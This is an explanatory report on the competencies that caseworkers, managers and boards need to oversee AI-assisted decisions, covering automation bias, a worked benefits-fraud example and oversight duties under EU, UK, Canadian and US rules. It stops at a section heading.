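# Governance competencies for AI decisions among non-technical professionals

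## What overseeing an AI-assisted decision involves

Many organisations now use AI systems to advise on decisions about people. Benefits agencies score claims for fraud risk, hospitals run scans through software that marks suspected bleeding, and employers rank job applicants. A person usually still makes the decision, and that person is rarely an engineer. Caseworkers, doctors, recruiters, their managers and the boards above them approve, act on or answer for the outputs of systems they did not build. Human oversight means that people with the necessary authority check, correct, override or stop such a system. Governance competencies are the abilities they need to do this well.

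A decision is AI-assisted when a person makes it after seeing an AI system's output, and automated when a system makes it without a person weighing the individual case. The difference can be small, as when an officer approves two hundred recommendations an hour, seeing the outputs but hardly weighing the cases.

A hypothetical benefits officer decides requests for payment. Each file comes with a fraud-risk score. An AI system recommends holding the payment if the score is above a fixed threshold and paying if it is below. She can follow the recommendation or override it by deciding differently.

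*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. Someone has to notice when an output, or a pattern of outputs, is going wrong, and someone has to be able to do something about it. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It sets out the problem but does not test whether oversight works.

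### Three roles

The officer has authority to decide only one case at a time, and she has information about that case that the system may lack.

Her manager approves or buys the system, sets the threshold, and can restrict or suspend its use. The manager may never open a file but can see error rates across thousands of them. A board member or senior official above them both answers for the system to courts, regulators and the public. That person has to judge whether the organisation should be using the system at all, and whether the officer has the time and authority that her job description assumes.

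In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist overrides a wrong reading of one scan, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it fails. One person can hold several roles, as when the radiologist who corrects a report also tells the committee about a run of similar mistakes. In a hiring case, the researchers found a risk that two people formally designated as overseers might each assume the other was watching. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly divides oversight among people "over the loop" for approval, "on the loop" for monitoring, and "in the loop" for individual cases where the stakes are high or the person affected is vulnerable.

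How far agencies can rely on the officer's oversight is disputed. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and argued that most research shows people cannot reliably do what such policies expect of them at the moment of decision. Worse, he argued, the officer's presence makes a bad system look acceptable and leaves her with the blame. He wants agencies to show in writing, before adoption, that an algorithm belongs in the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to get public approval. If he is right, the competence of the manager and the senior official matters most.

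The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a real system similar to the example. It uses a machine-learning model to flag risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to DWP's public record of December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an employee reviews each high-risk request and approves or declines it. The employee does not see the risk rating and does not know that the model made the referral, because the department mixes those files with a control group. By hiding the rating, a manager has already removed the temptation to defer to it. The record names the head of the department's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the senior responsible owner and lists required training as "N/A".

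An officer who reviews requests one at a time cannot detect some of a model's faults, however much she knows. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment from July 2025, compared how often the model referred different groups with how often those referrals proved correct. The model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, yet officers rejected the two groups' referred requests at about the same rate. It also referred some age groups more often, and those referrals were less often correct. The department kept using the model and committed to retraining it. In August 2026 the IMA, an outside watchdog for citizens' rights, closed its own inquiry into nationality and the model with no further action (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

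The department counts a referral as correct if the officer then declines the payment, so the manager's evidence about the model depends on the officer's judgement. If officers tended to go along with referrals, the model would look better than it was. Hiding the score only partly guards against this.

### Reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct AI advice. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, emphasizes the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. An officer who approves everything a highly accurate system recommends will get good results, but she is merely complying, and her results will get worse as soon as the system's do.

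These terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. People also follow a system to save time or reduce their workload, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. An officer with forty files left at four o'clock may follow a score she distrusts, and a questionnaire about her trust in AI would not show that she had followed it.

Some experiments measure over-reliance more finely by asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone switches from the right answer to the system's wrong one. An officer who would have made the same mistake unaided is not counted, although she has over-relied by the broader definition. Over-reliance figures from different experiments are therefore not always comparable.

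Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when available information shows it to be wrong. It is one cause of over-reliance, which can also occur without it when the file holds no contrary evidence. For example, a system might recommend holding a payment because the claimant's reported income looks false, while a genuine payslip in the file confirms the income. An officer who holds the payment shows automation bias. If the file contained no payslip or other contrary evidence, she would be accepting wrong advice without automation bias.

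In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which a reviewer never looks at a document such as a payslip, from a strong form, in which she reads it but still defers to the system. They connect the weak form with negligence and the strong form with giving up one's own judgement. The remedies presumably differ too, since a reminder to check the documents does little for someone who has already read them. The paper excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload from automation bias, which would make the manager responsible for those errors.

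Researchers split the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a 1992 flight-simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them complied, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. The benefits officer would make an error of omission if she overlooked a forged bank statement because the score was low.

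Automation bias also occurs outside cockpits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, with a size that varies by task, interface and accountability. A much older review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency, a closely related failure to keep checking, in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. A better system does not necessarily help either. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites an earlier review in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

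### Why suspicion is not enough

Making officers warier, as a remedy, may lead them to reject right advice as well as wrong advice. In an illustrative set of 1,000 files, the system is right on 900 and wrong on 100, and rejecting its advice is assumed always to reverse the outcome. An officer then gains a correct decision by overriding wrong advice and loses one by overriding right advice.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Overrides | Correct overrides | Files right |
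|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Trusting officer | 855 (95%) | 60 (60%) | 85 | 40 | 895 |
| Wary officer | 765 (85%) | 50 (50%) | 185 | 50 | 815 |
| Discerning officer | 882 (98%) | 20 (20%) | 98 | 80 | 962 |

Both officers decide fewer files correctly than the system would alone. The wary officer catches ten more of the system's errors than the trusting one, but she gets 80 fewer files right overall because she also rejects 135 good recommendations.

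If *a* is the share of right advice an officer accepts and *b* the share of wrong advice she accepts, she gets 900*a* + 100(1 − *b*) files right. That exceeds 900 only when the share of wrong advice she rejects, 1 − *b*, is more than nine times the share of right advice she rejects, 1 − *a*. The ratio is eight for the trusting officer, a little over three for the wary officer, and forty for the discerning officer. An officer meets this condition when more than half of her overrides are correct.

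A manager who watched only the override rate would learn very little about how well officers decide. The trusting officer overrides 8.5% of files and the discerning officer 9.8%, so they would look alike on a dashboard, but the discerning officer makes 67 more correct decisions.

Signal detection theory, a psychological theory of how people pick out faint signals from noise, explains the pattern. It distinguishes between a person's ability to tell signal from noise and the threshold at which they report a signal. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Suspicion lowers the threshold without changing the ability. Under the theory's standard assumptions, if the trusting officer became wary enough to reject 15% of correct advice, with the same ability, she would catch about 64 errors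 instead of 40 but get only about 829 files right. If she instead became less suspicious and rejected just 1% of correct advice, she would catch about 17 errors and get about 908 files right, more than the system does.

None of this shows that managers should generally defer to the system. The example counts every mistake equally, but wrongly refusing money to a hungry family is more serious than making a small overpayment. Raw accuracy also makes a system look better than it is when fraud is rare. If 50 of the 1,000 requests were fraudulent, a system that recommended paying every one would be right about 950 of them but catch no fraud. Part of the manager's job is to decide which mistakes matter more, since that can't be calculated from accuracy figures.

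Experiments show that human participation can make decisions more or less accurate than the AI's alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Humans with AI did better than humans alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people scored 55%, and people with the AI's advice scored 69%, four points below the AI alone. In an experiment with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with advice.

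Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, though the experiments predate today's systems. If the hypothesis holds, an officer whose system outperforms her on ordinary files will add most where she has information the system lacks.

### Technical skilling and governance judgement

Suppose the officer opens a file with a very high score. The claimant has had three addresses in five months and opened a bank account last week. A letter from a women's refuge appears further down the file.

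Technical skilling is training in how AI works or how to operate AI tools. An officer with this training may know that developers trained the model on past cases, in which recent moves and new accounts were associated with fraud. She may also know how to prompt a chatbot to summarize the file. The training helps her understand that a high score means the claim resembles earlier fraudulent claims, and does not establish that the claimant committed fraud.

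Governance judgement is the ability to decide whether, where and how far to rely on an AI system, and to act when it should not be relied on. For this file, the officer has to ask whether the agency may use the score for this kind of request at all, and what the score leaves out. It leaves out the letter, which explains both the moves and the new account, so she has good reason to depart from the recommendation and pay. She also has to decide whom to tell. If this is the third refuge case with a high score this month, correcting her own file won't prevent the same error in other officers' files, so she needs to reach the manager who can change or suspend the system.

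A data scientist could explain the score far better than she can but might still not know the agency's rules on refuge residents. Higher up, a manager may understand a table of error rates but not know whether a disparity between age groups is a reason to retrain a model while it runs or to switch it off.

There is still a serious case for technical training. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight increasingly requires technical competencies specific to AI. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that AI literacy, loosely the knowledge and skill to use AI and understand its limits, is one of several interacting factors that shape automation bias. Others include professional expertise and the effort that checking requires. Explanations of an AI's output may impress people who cannot follow them, and Romeo and Conti warn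 that such explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, especially in less experienced professionals with low AI literacy.

Technical training may not be enough to prepare someone to oversee AI-assisted decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that oversight usually falls to experts in the subject of the decision or to people trained to detect AI failures. It draws on four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and fitting intentions. A machine learning course might help with access to information, but it cannot give an overseer permission to override a decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that EU law requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. This requirement does not settle what kind of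 training provides that competence. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of training overseers as inconsistent.

If technical training produces governance judgement, officers who take a course should accept more of a system's correct advice and less of its incorrect advice, and managers should be more willing to restrict a system when the figures justify it. Higher scores on a test about AI would not be enough to show this. Nor would a rise in overrides, since an officer who is merely wary of the system also overrides it more often.

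## Who is accountable for an AI-assisted decision, and what the law asks of them

Suppose the officer misses the refuge letter, follows the score and holds the payment. A supplier built a model that treats recent moves as a sign of fraud. The agency bought it, and the manager set the threshold and the number of files that officers must clear each day. The officer made the decision. Laws on AI-assisted decisions place most of their duties on the supplier and the agency, but the public may well blame the officer.

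### Who answers for what

The European Union's main law on AI is the AI Act of 2024, which covers AI systems sold or used there. Under the Act, the supplier of a system is the "provider", and an organisation that uses it under its own authority is the "deployer". The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that generally count as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also count as high-risk.

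Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows how the Act divides duties. The provider of a high-risk system must put it through a conformity assessment before sale and write instructions for use. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, which known circumstances could make it risky and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A manager choosing a fraud-scoring system would depend heavily on these instructions.

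The deployer must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the people it makes decisions about that it uses the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An agency can do this only if someone notices the problem and reports it. In the refuge cases, an officer would have to report the third one to her manager.

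A deployer can also become a provider by giving a system a new, high-risk purpose. For example, an agency that adapted a general-purpose chatbot to decide who gets benefits would take on the provider's duties. A manager might do this without realising that it changed the agency's legal position.

The manager and the officer hardly appear in the Act. Providers must set out the responsibilities of their management and staff in writing, but Article 26, which lists the deployer's duties, has no equivalent requirement and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. DWP names a senior responsible owner for its Universal Credit model, but an EU agency could comply with Article 26 without naming one. Employment contracts, professional rules and administrative law still apply to the officer, so she can face discipline for a decision even where the Act puts every relevant duty on her employer.

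### How blame reaches the nearest person

Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed, then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another reading and wrongly concluded there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that, without human failures,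 the accident would have been minor.

Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects to stopping the explanation there. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. Designers had also built a control room that hid what the operators needed to see.

Certification can also shift blame onto the human operator. Under the aviation rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. After the autopilot disconnected on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the crew lost control and all 228 people on board died. The certification covered the software but not how pilots worked with it, so only the pilots could count as having failed. An agency has the same gap if it tests the accuracy of its fraud score but never tests how officers work with the score.

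Her third case, which is closer to a legal question, is a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off in autonomous mode. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

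Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and does not address legal liability. She also gives a counterexample to her argument, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, investigators had months to work before the story became public, and the blame went to the manufacturer. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

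By that comparison, the benefits officer is badly exposed to blame, because the letter that should have changed her mind was in the file. But Elish's cases are sudden, heavily reported accidents, whereas wrong benefit decisions usually accumulate quietly. The inquiries into Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal placed much of the responsibility on people far above the caseworkers.

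### AI literacy under Article 4

Article 4 of the AI Act concerns staff training and covers all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. It has applied since 2 February 2025. In its original form, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others operating AI on their behalf.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Under an added provision, they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. They must still take account of what their staff already know, the setting in which they use the system and the people on whom they use it.

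The change matters when an agency's officers all complete a course and still misread a risk score. Under the original wording, a regulator could have asked whether the officers' literacy was sufficient, although "to their best extent" already gave the agency some leeway. The regulator can probably ask only whether the course was a reasonable measure for those officers and that system under the new wording.

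In the recital explaining the change, the European Union reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and placed an extra burden especially on smaller firms. The European Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and a board of member states' representatives must recommend common objectives. In the same recital, the European Union suggests two competence frameworks as possible starting points, one for citizens in general and one for primary and secondary schools.

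The Act defines AI literacy too broadly to settle what a course should contain. The definition covers the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way, and awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A morning's training on writing prompts could fit it, as could training on when to override a fraud score.

The original Article 4 also did not require anyone to pass a test. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, a law firm's note written before the amendment, advised that organisations needed no formal certification but should keep records of training sessions and workshops. A record that an officer attended training does not show whether she can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

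### Overseeing high-risk systems under Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 is mostly a rule about design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, and these have to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider must then supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, which look like this in the refuge case:

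| What Article 14(4) requires the system to enable | What it would mean for the refuge file |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the model treats recent moves as a sign of fraud, and notice that high scores keep landing on refuge residents |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Recognise that a high score makes it tempting to stop reading |
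| Interpret the output correctly | Read the score as a resemblance to past fraud cases, which is not proof of fraud |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Pay the claimant despite the recommendation |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Suspend scoring for this kind of claim, which is more likely to be the manager's job |

These abilities come close to governance judgement. Some need technical knowledge, such as understanding what the model learned from past cases, and others need the agency's permission. But the provider's duty is to enable them "as appropriate and proportionate", which it can do even if no officer ever uses them. An officer with two minutes per file may still approve everything, even if the screen shows a clear explanation of the score and has a working override button.

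The rule on automation bias is particularly modest, requiring only a design that lets overseers remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system. An officer who is fully aware of this tendency and has read the refuge letter can still defer to the score.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Because competence and training are listed separately, a certificate of attendance should not be enough on its own. Authority means at least that the officer may depart from the recommendation. The Act does not define support, but it would make little sense if it didn't include time to read the file.

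The softening of Article 4 should not change this rule. The new sentence about not guaranteeing anyone's literacy refers to "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4, so an agency with a high-risk system cannot use it to justify putting an incompetent person in charge of oversight.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

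Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The date for AI in regulated products, which will often include hospital software that reads scans, is 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use have even longer to comply. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's rules for such systems apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A benefits agency that introduced its fraud score in early 2027 could therefore have until 2030 to appoint competent overseers under Article 26, while a private employer with an unchanged tool for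 ranking applicants might have no deadline.

### When human involvement is meaningful

Data protection law already applies to many of these decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

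Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an agency adds an officer to the process, the decision may fall outside Article 22, and the claimant may lose its protections. This gives the agency a reason to add an officer whether or not she improves its decisions.

European data protection authorities tried to close the gap in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under those guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

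The EU Court of Justice considered the supplier's responsibility in its *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, it gave her only an outline of its method, arguing that the bank had made the decision and SCHUFA had only supplied a number.

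The Court disagreed, reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score. The calculation was automated profiling, and it significantly affected the woman because, as the German court had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. So where a lender "draws strongly" on such a score, the agency that calculates it is making an automated decision. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would owe people nothing under Article 22 and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

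The judgment makes it harder for a supplier to argue that the human at the end of the process made the decision. If officers nearly always follow an outside company's fraud score, the scoring may itself be the decision. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A court that looked only at that rate could hardly distinguish the trusting officer in the 1,000-file example from the discerning one.

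In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, partly to make clear that a contract can justify an automated decision even when a person could have made it.

The United Kingdom has replaced its rules on solely automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new provisions taking effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not otherwise define the phrase, but ministers can make regulations stating that particular kinds of involvement do or do not qualify.

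The Act also relaxes the underlying rule, so organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people, let them make representations, offer human intervention and allow them to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. A UK employer therefore has less reason than before to add a nominal reviewer, since it can often automate the decision openly and offer a human review afterwards, though that reviewer also needs to be competent.

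UK guidance has been more specific about reviewers than the statute. Green cites guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, published in 2020, before the Act. Under it, reviewers should actively check a recommendation, have real influence, including the authority and competence to go against it, and weigh factors beyond the system's output. An officer who read the refuge letter and could pay the claimant without asking anyone would fit this description. The guidance gives an employer no way to find out whether she would notice the letter.

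DWP hides the risk rating from its reviewers, so they cannot simply follow it, and their involvement looks meaningful under these tests. But they also cannot weigh or interpret the recommendation, which the 2020 guidance expected reviewers to do. Hiding the score probably serves the purpose of the law better than showing it to a reviewer who looks at it and agrees, but it does not explain how the department chose the files for review.

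### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement and training when a decision could do more harm. It binds federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as systems that replace them. The government has amended it several times, including in June 2025. Before using a system, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. At levels I and II, where decisions have little or moderate impact, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

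The training requirements rise in the same way. Level II requires documentation on how the system is designed and how it works. Level III adds training courses. At level IV, the courses must recur, and the department must have a way to verify that employees have completed them.

This is the most concrete training provision among the rules compared here, but it has two limits. The course covers the system's design, function and implementation, which is closer to technical training than to learning when a score should not apply. The department only has to verify that officers complete the course, so an officer could take it every year and still hold the refuge resident's payment.

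In the United States, no general federal law sets training requirements for people who use AI in decisions. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 to replace an earlier one. Its minimum practices apply to high-impact AI, broadly defined as systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had a year to adopt the practices or stop using the systems, though senior AI officials can grant waivers.

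Those practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies must also ensure that operators have enough training to interpret the system's output and act on it. Unlike the Canadian directive, the memorandum mentions assessing operators as well as training them. It lets each agency decide what the assessment involves, so one agency could use a multiple-choice quiz and another could watch officers decide real files.

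The memorandum binds only government agencies. A recruiter at an American company who rejects applicants on an AI system's advice has to follow discrimination law and any state rules on AI, but the memorandum's training requirement does not apply to her.

### Can people do what these rules expect?

Green doubts that people can do what such rules expect of them. He found three broad approaches in the policies he surveyed and considers each inadequate. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be meaningful.

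An organization can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve whatever appears on the screen. Letting officials override the algorithm does not help if they override it in the wrong cases, as the wary officer in the example does. None of the policies Green examined defined meaningful oversight. Some required explanations or training, but he found little evidence that these enable people to catch an algorithm's errors reliably.

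*Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), a short Ford School notice, summarizes Green's comments to the *Financial Times* about reviews of banned Gmail accounts. He said that tight schedules and large caseloads make overseers' work harder. The competence that Article 26 requires would be of little help to an officer whose agency gave her no time to use it.

Green's other objection is that the officer's presence shields a bad system and leaves her with the blame. This is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but Green argues that the policies themselves help to create it.

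At present, an agency can assume that an officer will catch the model's mistakes until something goes wrong. Green's proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, would require the agency to provide evidence and get public approval before relying on that assumption. For the fraud score, the manager would presumably have to test it with real officers and count how many bad recommendations they caught.

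Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that a person may be involved in a decision not only to catch errors but also to slow the process down, treat the people affected with dignity or take responsibility. They want lawmakers to specify which job the person has and to regulate the human and the machine as one system. A claimant who has lost her income may reasonably want to explain herself to someone, even if that person is no more accurate than the model. This is a good reason to keep officers, but it does not justify a rule that relies on them to find errors.

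Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts much of the evidence that human overseers are unreliable. He proposes checking the overseers too, using principles borrowed from the way democracies limit the power of officials. These include requiring overseers to justify what they do, limiting how long they serve and making some decisions collectively. He also distinguishes oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects one afterwards, since the two can fail for different reasons. Like Green, he favours institutional remedies, but he focuses more on improving human oversight and less on whether an agency should have the algorithm.

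Green's conclusion may also be too general. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the benefit of combining people with AI depended heavily on the task, and some experiments have improved oversight by changing the procedure. If oversight works in some settings, a law could require it there and restrict the algorithm elsewhere. But an agency would still have to find out which setting it is in, as Green asks, so his demand for evidence seems stronger than his pessimism about human oversight.

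The public approval stage is harder to defend as a universal rule. A large benefits agency could run a trial and hold a consultation before adopting a fraud score, but a small town council with one caseworker and a purchased tool could not do so for every system. The council could, however, rely on the published results of a larger body's trial.

The AI Act contains a weaker version of Green's idea. Before first using most Annex III systems, public bodies and private firms that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights and send the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The assessment must describe the human oversight measures and what the organisation will do if the risks materialise. It does not have to include evidence that the oversight works, and the organisation does not have to wait for approval.

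### How anyone would test competence

The EU, UK and Canadian rules and the American memorandum do not specify how to test whether an overseer is competent. The AI Act requires "necessary" competence but does not specify what it is necessary for. UK law requires human involvement to be meaningful, Canada's directive requires verification of training attendance, and the American memorandum leaves assessment to agencies.

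This may be partly deliberate. A radiologist and a benefits officer need to know different things, so a single exam for both would be useless. A fixed test might also encourage employers to teach to it. But a law could leave the content open and still require each organisation to show that its overseers catch errors in the system they use.

European Commission guidelines may supply some of the missing detail before the duties apply. The Commission already had to issue guidelines on Article 14, and a European Union amendment now requires them for Article 26 as well. The amendment sets no separate deadline for the Article 26 guidelines, although its recitals call for supporting measures to be ready in good time. The Commission must pay particular attention to smaller firms and local public authorities, which are the least likely to have a specialist who could design a test.

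The six months of logs that the AI Act requires may show how often an officer departed from the score, but not whether she was right to do so. To find that out, the agency could place files with known answers among her ordinary work, though none of these rules requires it to.

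## What competency frameworks say non-technical professionals need

A competency framework lists what people in a given job should know and be able to do. Employers use these frameworks to plan training and write job descriptions, and several public bodies have published one for AI. EU law requires overseers to have the "necessary competence" but doesn't define it, and these frameworks could help to do so. But most of them describe what an organisation needs to adopt AI, whereas an overseer sometimes has to decide against using it. It therefore helps to start with a theory of what makes oversight effective.

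### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and six colleagues from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology set out a theory of effective oversight. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they define an overseer as effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

**Causal power** is the ability to change the relevant outcome. The benefits officer has it if she can pay the refuge resident despite the high score, but not if a supervisor automatically reverses every override. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options".

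**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and an action that would reduce it. The officer does not need perfect knowledge, but she may need social as well as technical knowledge. If she does not know how refuges work, three addresses in five months may look suspicious even after she has read the letter.

**Self-control** is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can undermine it. One of the paper's examples is a person overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander.

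**Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests proper weight. An overseer can fail at this without malice. For example, a hiring manager who must both correct unfairness in an AI ranking and invite only the best candidates faces a conflict if the only remedy is to invite people who look weaker on paper. An officer who must clear a fixed number of files each day faces a similar conflict.

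Sterz and colleagues define competence roughly as knowing what to do and being able to do it. The other four conditions already cover most of this, so competence is not a fifth condition.

The researchers also use the first three conditions to test for moral responsibility. On this view, if the officer had two minutes for the file and could not have found the letter in that time, she was not responsible for missing it. A manager who set the quota, knew its effects and could have changed it would be responsible. They warn against treating this test as a legal definition.

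*Don't blame me* (2026) supports part of this account. In its experiment, people oversaw an AI system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The results concern how responsible people feel and do not show who would be better at preventing crashes.

Sterz and colleagues did not test their theory, and it would be hard to refute, because someone who can prevent a harm, knows how, is in control of herself and wants to prevent it will presumably do so. Sterz and colleagues also do not say how much of each condition is enough. The theory is more useful for diagnosing failures, because it distinguishes an officer who did not know what to do from one who knew but was not allowed to do it.

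### What training can supply

According to Sterz and colleagues, training could in principle help with all four conditions. The table applies their account to the benefits office.

| Condition | What training could add | What the employer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Practice in using the override procedure | An override that takes effect, and permission to use it |
| Epistemic access | Practice on files where the system was wrong | Time to read the file, and information about the system |
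| Self-control | Recognising when her attention is slipping | A bearable caseload and work that is not monotonous |
| Fitting intentions | Understanding what her oversight is for | Targets that do not conflict with careful review |

Training can help most with epistemic access. It can teach an officer to use the powers she has but can't give her new ones, so it can help least with causal power.

The researchers distinguish subject knowledge from training in oversight. A doctor who is expert in a disease is more likely to notice a wrong diagnosis than one who knows little about it, and an AI course would not make up for that lack of knowledge. They also point out that Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act covers understanding a system's output but does not mention its input. The officer needs to know about both. If she knows that the model's input never includes letters, she has a reason to read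 them herself.

An officer who expects to explain her decisions may pay closer attention. But if she has to file a report every time she overrides the AI system, and doubts that anyone will accept her reasons, she may follow advice that she thinks is wrong. A manager could reduce this problem by also asking for reasons in a sample of cases where officers agreed with the system.

Employers have less control over overseers' intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* says that designers cannot stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but suggests that a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

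### How the frameworks describe the job

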